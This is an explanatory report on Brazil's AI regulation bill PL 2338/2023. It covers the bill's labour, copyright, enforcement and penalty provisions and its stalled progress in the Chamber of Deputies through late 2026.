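The bill's labour rules are mostly guidelines for public policy, under which the authorities should support workers affected by AI and encourage training. Marcos Rogério wanted to delete the guidelines, which he considered bureaucratic. Humberto Costa and Rogério Carvalho wanted to add a guarantee of human review when an automated system punishes or dismisses a worker. Gomes rejected both proposals. According to the Senado Federal transcript *24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), he regarded the text as a minimum that the executive could build on.

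Data Privacy Brasil reports that he had already removed stronger provisions in November, at the request of CNI, the industry confederation. Those provisions dealt with mass layoffs and workers' participation in drafting reports on how AI affects their rights.

The rejected guarantee would have added less than it seems, because dismissal and worker evaluation are on the high-risk list, so article 6 would already let workers ask for human review. Losing the provisions on layoffs and participation matters more, because individual rights do not give workers a say before an employer installs a system.

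### Copyright

The creative industries wanted the bill to settle whether AI companies could train on their work without asking or paying. In April 2024, Pró-Música Brasil (2024) and other bodies asked senators to protect creators and performers through prior authorisation, transparency and payment. Artists later formed the "Responsible AI Front", which also called for authors to be credited. The committee's answer has four main steps.

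**Disclosure.** Article 62 requires developers to summarize the protected content they used and publish the summary on a website that is easy to find (text reproduced in Gandelman, 2026, *Indicação nº 76/2026*).

Article 63 lets scientific and educational institutions, libraries, archives and museums mine copyrighted works to develop AI. They must have lawful access to the works, have no commercial purpose, and use only what they need.

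Outside that exception, article 64 lets rights holders forbid the use of their works in developing AI. This gives the creators less protection than the prior authorisation they had asked for, because rights holders must act to stop the use.

Article 65 requires companies that use protected works to pay for them. The amount must be reasonable and reflect the company's size and how much its system's output competes with the originals.

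A university laboratory could therefore train a non-commercial model on lawfully obtained songs without paying. A company selling a music generator would have to disclose the songs it used, respect any refusals and pay for the rest. But songwriters would first have to find out that their songs were used, and a short summary of millions of works may not be detailed enough to show this.

Technology companies resisted the bill more widely. Brasil de Fato named Google and Meta among its opponents before the committee's vote. The more specific objections to the copyright rules appear in slides published by the Câmara dos Deputados, from a speaker at one of its later hearings:

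- A machine that mines works is learning from them, not copying them.
- Detailed disclosure could expose the data and methods that give a start-up its advantage, so developers should only have to name the database.
- Start-ups would also bear the costs, and the ban on commercial purposes in article 63 would make it harder to train AI in Brazil.

On disclosure, rights holders pointed out in reply that copyright law already requires anyone who reproduces a work to keep records that the author can inspect, according to their slides published by the Câmara dos Deputados. In another set of slides published there, a supporter of the copyright chapter called it essential, proposed additions to it, and argued that a lack of clear rules raises the risk of lawsuits.

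The objection about learning is the weakest, because developers normally have to copy works to assemble a training set, regardless of what the model retains. The objection about costs is stronger. Basing payment on company size would help start-ups, but they would still have to find and negotiate with many owners.

Senator Mecias de Jesus's *Emenda ao PL 2338/2023* would have allowed developers to use protected works if their main aim was not to reproduce or spread the originals, and would have deleted article 65. The Senate kept the payment rule, which goes further than the EU's AI Act. Article 53 of that act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content and respect owners' opt-outs, but does not require payment.

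### Who would enforce the law

The ANPD, the data protection authority, would coordinate the SIA. Sector regulators, such as the Central Bank in finance and the health regulator Anvisa in medicine, would apply the law in their own fields. Two councils, one of regulators and one of experts, would support them. The executive would choose the sector authorities and the councils' members.

Article 47 makes the ANPD responsible for enforcing the law in sectors that have no regulator. Carlos Portinho and Mecias de Jesus thought this created overlap and concentrated power. Gomes changed the wording to make clear that the ANPD would act only where no sector authority existed. Without such a rule, no one would enforce the law in much of the economy, including most shops and many employers.

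Laércio Oliveira asked for three seats in the SIA for business confederations. Gomes refused because the SIA coordinates public bodies and doesn't represent interest groups. Marcos Rogério wanted Congress to revise the law within three years. Under Article 78, the SIA would instead periodically study whether the law needs updating.

### Liability, penalties and small firms

Under the general liability rules that Gomes adopted, consumers would generally not have to prove fault, while other victims usually would. But the Civil Code also imposes liability without fault for activities that by their nature put others' rights at risk. To rely on that rule, a victim would have to persuade a court that the particular use of AI belongs in that category.

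Article 50 provides for warnings, fines, the suspension of systems and bans on processing data. A fine can reach 2% of the previous year's Brazilian revenue of a company or its group, excluding taxes, with a maximum of R$50 million per infraction.

Amin's *Emenda ao PL 2338/2023* sought to stop authorities from adding these penalties to those under the data protection law and the Consumer Protection Code for the same conduct. The Senate did not adopt it. The data protection law has the same 2% and R$50 million limits, and a company that misused applicants' data in an AI system might face both fines, possibly from the same authority.

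The bill also tries to make compliance easier. Article 55 covers regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test systems under a regulator's supervision with some rules relaxed. The companies would remain liable for harm to others. Regulators would set lighter requirements for small businesses and start-ups. Gomes rejected Carlos Viana's proposal for free-trade zones for data centres because duty-free imports could hurt Brazilian equipment makers.

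### An example: buying a hiring filter

Suppose a retail chain with annual revenue in Brazil of R$800 million after taxes buys software that ranks CVs and rejects the lowest-scoring applicants. The software's maker is the developer and the chain is the deployer. Screening applicants is a high-risk use under article 14, whether or not the chain has done a preliminary assessment.

The chain would have to tell applicants that it uses AI. If a rejected applicant asked, it would have to explain the result, allow a challenge and arrange a human review. It would also have to document and test the system, define how staff supervise it, act against bias and report serious incidents.

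It is less clear whether the chain must do an impact assessment, because Article 25 refers to a developer or deployer that puts a system on the market, and the chain only uses the software internally. The software's maker clearly has to do one. A cautious chain would ask for a copy and add its own check on how the filter treats its applicants, since the maker can't know who will apply. The ANPD would probably supervise the chain, unless the executive assigned oversight of recruitment to another authority.

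For a company with R$800 million in revenue, the maximum fine for one infraction would be 2% of revenue, or R$16 million. For a group with R$4 billion in revenue, 2% would be R$80 million, but the cap would limit the fine to R$50 million. The cap would lower the maximum fine for any company with revenue above R$2.5 billion, so the largest companies would risk a smaller share of their revenue than medium-sized ones.

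The EU's AI Act takes the opposite approach for large companies. For most breaches of the duties on high-risk systems, Article 99 caps fines at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The lower amount applies only to small and medium-sized firms.

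## What has happened to the bill since, and how is it judged?

PL 2338/2023 has been in the Chamber of Deputies since 17 March 2025, longer than the CTIA existed. It was still waiting for a vote there on 19 November 2026, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula prioriza regulação da IA e cotas no streaming* (2026).

### The Chamber's special committee

The Chamber sent the bill to a special committee, as its rules require when more than four standing committees would otherwise have to judge a bill's merits. Luisa Canziani, who wrote the Chamber's lighter text for PL 21/2020, became the committee's chair. The rapporteur is Aguinaldo Ribeiro of the Progressives, who was also rapporteur for the 2023 tax reform.

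The Chamber of Deputies' special committee on artificial intelligence held twelve public hearings between 20 May and 30 September 2025, with outside speakers from the second onward, according to a report by Data Privacy Brasil (2025). The organisation is also a participant in the debate and sent the committee its own proposals that September (*Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados*, 2025). The committee was still collecting views on 24 November, when it held a seminar in Fortaleza, which two of the Chamber's legislative consultants summarised (Carneiro and Fernandes, *Informação Técnica*).

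Some of the advice would reverse concessions from the Senate. One speaker at the eleventh hearing wanted to make the preliminary assessment compulsory again but simpler, with a method defined within two years, according to a summary by the Câmara dos Deputados. A short compulsory check would partly address the objection about bureaucracy and still give regulators a record of each company's reasoning. The same speaker acknowledged that the bill already allows lighter rules for start-ups and small firms, and suggested extending them to smaller municipalities.

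### What the rapporteur might change

Ribeiro had still not finished his report in June 2026, so his public remarks are the best guide to his intentions, though they are not very specific. At a forum in Lisbon that month, he argued for a "living law" on AI, according to PB Agora's *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende ‘Lei Viva’ para IA* (2026), presumably meaning one that can change with the technology. The Senate text already partly allows for this, with its open high-risk list and periodic reviews.

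Ribeiro has been clearer about what he would leave out. Sobreira (2026), in *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*, reported that on 17 June Ribeiro told journalists he did not intend to add tax incentives for data centres to the bill. A provisional measure (a presidential order that lapses unless Congress approves it in time) had offered such incentives but had expired. A separate bill to replace it was waiting in the Senate, and Ribeiro had asked Pacheco and the Senate's president, Davi Alcolumbre, to help advance it. Keeping the incentives out of the AI bill avoids a dispute over tax breaks, but it also means that Ribeiro can't use them to win over deputies who see the bill mainly as a burden on investment.

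### Why the Chamber did not vote in 2026

In early June a vote looked possible. Sobreira (2026), in *IA, maioridade penal e Banco Central estarão no centro da agenda*, listed AI regulation among the main subjects before Congress in the week of 8 June. On the 9th the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week. He gave three reasons, according to Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*:

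- Ribeiro had not finished his report.
- The Chamber's agenda was blocked. Under the constitution, overdue provisional measures and bills that the president has marked as urgent can stop the Chamber from voting on most other matters.
- The Chamber was still talking to the Senate about the text.

The third reason may be the most important. According to the headline of Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*, the vote was conditional on alignment with the Senate. The Senate has the final say on any changes, so deputies who want theirs to last need the senators' agreement, which is easier to get before the vote than after.

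By mid-July Congress had put the vote off until after the October elections, as Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported. It warned that companies faced a regulatory vacuum while having to meet strict electoral court rules. The data protection law, the Consumer Protection Code and the Civil Code already apply to AI, so "vacuum" is too strong, but Brazil still lacks AI-specific duties such as impact assessments for high-risk systems.

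Ribeiro kept the digital economy on his agenda during the campaign, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026). His task had also grown. The CTIA had dealt with seven proposals attached to the bill, and on 1 October there were 37, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

Deputies have also advanced narrower bills. In June 2026 the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a bill on the rights of AI consumers, which would require transparency, human review of automated decisions and audits against discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). The same committee approved PL 6706/25, which would apply data protection rules to the data that AI systems use, according to Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova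 regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial*. Committee approval does not make either bill law. The consumer bill overlaps with the rights in PL 2338/2023, and if both passed without coordination, a company could face two sets of rules on the same decision.

### What can still happen

Little time remains in 2026. According to Alves (2026), in *Desenrola, big techs e bets*, the legislative year officially ends on 22 December, but the government wanted the main votes done by the 17th. The deputies and senators elected in October take their seats on 1 February 2027.

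The bill would carry over to the next legislature because the Chamber's rules, which shelve many unfinished bills at the end of a four-year legislature, exempt those that came from the Senate. The special committee would be dissolved, as temporary committees end with the legislature. The new Chamber would have to create another one or take the bill straight to the plenary, and it could choose a different rapporteur. The 2025 hearings would remain on record, but many of the deputies voting would not have taken part in them.

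If the Chamber amends the text, the Senate can accept or reject the changes but can't write new wording. The Senate treats a full substitute from the Chamber as a series of amendments, so it could keep the Chamber's version of one chapter and restore its own version of another. This could produce a law that neither house drafted as a whole, which is another reason for the two houses to agree first.

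Once Congress passes the bill, the president has fifteen working days to sign or veto it. He can veto whole articles, paragraphs or items, but not single words. He could, for example, veto the article on paying copyright holders and sign the rest. To override a veto, Congress needs an absolute majority in each house, which is 257 deputies and 41 senators.

### What the Lula government wants

The government has supported regulation in general, but its ministries have pursued different aims. Brasil de Fato reported that the economic and industry ministries joined the last Senate negotiations in November 2024 and that the government backed a weaker text. It accused the government of helping to dismantle the proposal, and contrasted this with Lula's call at that month's G20 summit for AI governance that maximises opportunities and mitigates risks. The contrast is less sharp than it suggests,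 since a ministry that wants fewer duties on companies can cite the goal of maximising opportunities. The Culture Ministry has a narrower interest in the bill, and sent its copyright secretary, Marcos Alves de Souza, to a hearing in Congress, according to a Senado Federal transcript.

Most of the government's planned AI spending is for development. In July 2024, while the CTIA was still at work, the government presented the Brazilian AI Plan (PBIA), with a budget of about R$23 billion for 2024 to 2028. The plan aims to give Brazil a world-class supercomputer, language models trained in Portuguese, more trained workers and better public services. Innovation in companies gets about R$13.8 billion, and infrastructure and research get about R$5.8 billion. Support for regulation and governance gets about R$0.1 billion, less than half of one percent. This split helps explain why ministries responsible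 for industry would worry about rules that might slow the investment. It does not prove that the government cares little about regulation, because writing rules costs far less than building computers.

Regulation also needs a bill from the president, because under article 61 of the constitution only the president can propose laws that create bodies of the federal administration. Gomes's last-minute change authorises the executive to create the SIA, but it may not avoid this requirement, because the Supreme Court has held that a president's signature does not validate a bill proposed by someone without the authority to do so. If the court saw the SIA as a new body, it could strike down the part of the law that provides for enforcement.

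The executive appears to have acted on this. In May 2026, Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026) predicted that PL 2338/2023 would return to the Chamber's agenda together with a complementary bill from the executive that creates the SIA. The article wrongly calls the Senate's vote unanimous, although four senators had registered their opposition. A separate bill would still be the obvious remedy for the constitutional problem, but it would create a timing problem. Bills from the president start in the Chamber, so the Senate would have to review this one in full, even if it had only the Chamber's amendments to PL 2338/2023 left to consider.

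How much effort the government will put into a vote is unclear. Lula won another term in October, and JOTA's *O que esperar do governo Lula na Pauta Digital* (2026) expected AI regulation to return to the executive's agenda in that term, in a Congress with a changed balance of forces. Reports on the government's plans for the rest of 2026 disagree:

| Date | Source | Government priorities for the end of the year |
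|---|---|---|
| 4 November | Sanabia (2026), in *Señalan prioridades legislativas de Lula hasta fin de año* | Online betting ban, free public transport at weekends, tax reform rules, 2027 budget, appointments |
| 19 November | Jornal de Brasília | AI regulation, streaming quotas |
| 25 November | Alves | Debt relief, rules for big technology companies, online betting ban, 2027 budget |

The lists come from different journalists, so the differences between them may reflect the journalists' different contacts in the government more than changes of mind. On 3 December the Chamber finished voting on a different digital bill, the executive's bill on competition in digital markets, according to the Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*.

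### How critics and supporters judge the Senate text

Some in industry see a need for an AI law, though the Senate debates might suggest more uniform opposition. In its study of the bill, FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of the state of Minas Gerais, first describes AI's benefits for productivity and costs, then argues that the lack of a specific law creates legal uncertainty and makes it harder to adopt the technology safely and ethically. On this view, companies could benefit from clear rules, and the dispute is over what those rules should be.

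Jornal Empresas e Negócios argued in May 2026 that the Senate text, if left unchanged, could create uncertainty instead of the predictability it is meant to provide. The criticism has some merit, because the high-risk list is open and the test for systemic risk is vague. The executive has also not yet chosen the sector authorities, so a company cannot be sure who would supervise it. But there would be uncertainty without the law too, because courts would have to work out case by case how general rules on fault and consumer protection apply to AI.

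Claims about the bill's cost or its effect on innovation are harder to assess. Much of the cost would depend on rules that regulators have not written, such as how often a company must redo an impact assessment and how much lighter the requirements for small firms would be. Any estimate based on the Senate text alone would rest mostly on guesses about those rules. The same uncertainty applies to supporters' prediction that the bill will attract investment by building trust.

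Critics on the other side, such as Data Privacy Brasil and Brasil de Fato, think the Senate conceded too much. They rely mainly on comparisons of successive drafts, which are good evidence that protections became weaker but can't show how much harm the removed provisions would have prevented.

### Has the bill influenced other countries?

Brasil de Fato wrote in 2024 that the bill could make Brazil a global reference for regulating AI, but this was a prediction about a stronger version that the Senate then weakened. There is no clear example so far of a foreign bill or official document that cites the Brazilian text or copies its provisions, which would be better evidence of influence. Outside influence on the bill is easier to find. For example, the Commission of Jurists used OECD recommendations. Legislators abroad will probably be most interested in the rule that AI companies must pay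 for the protected works they use, because it goes further than the EU's AI Act. They can't learn how the rule works in practice until Brazil has passed it and companies have started to pay.
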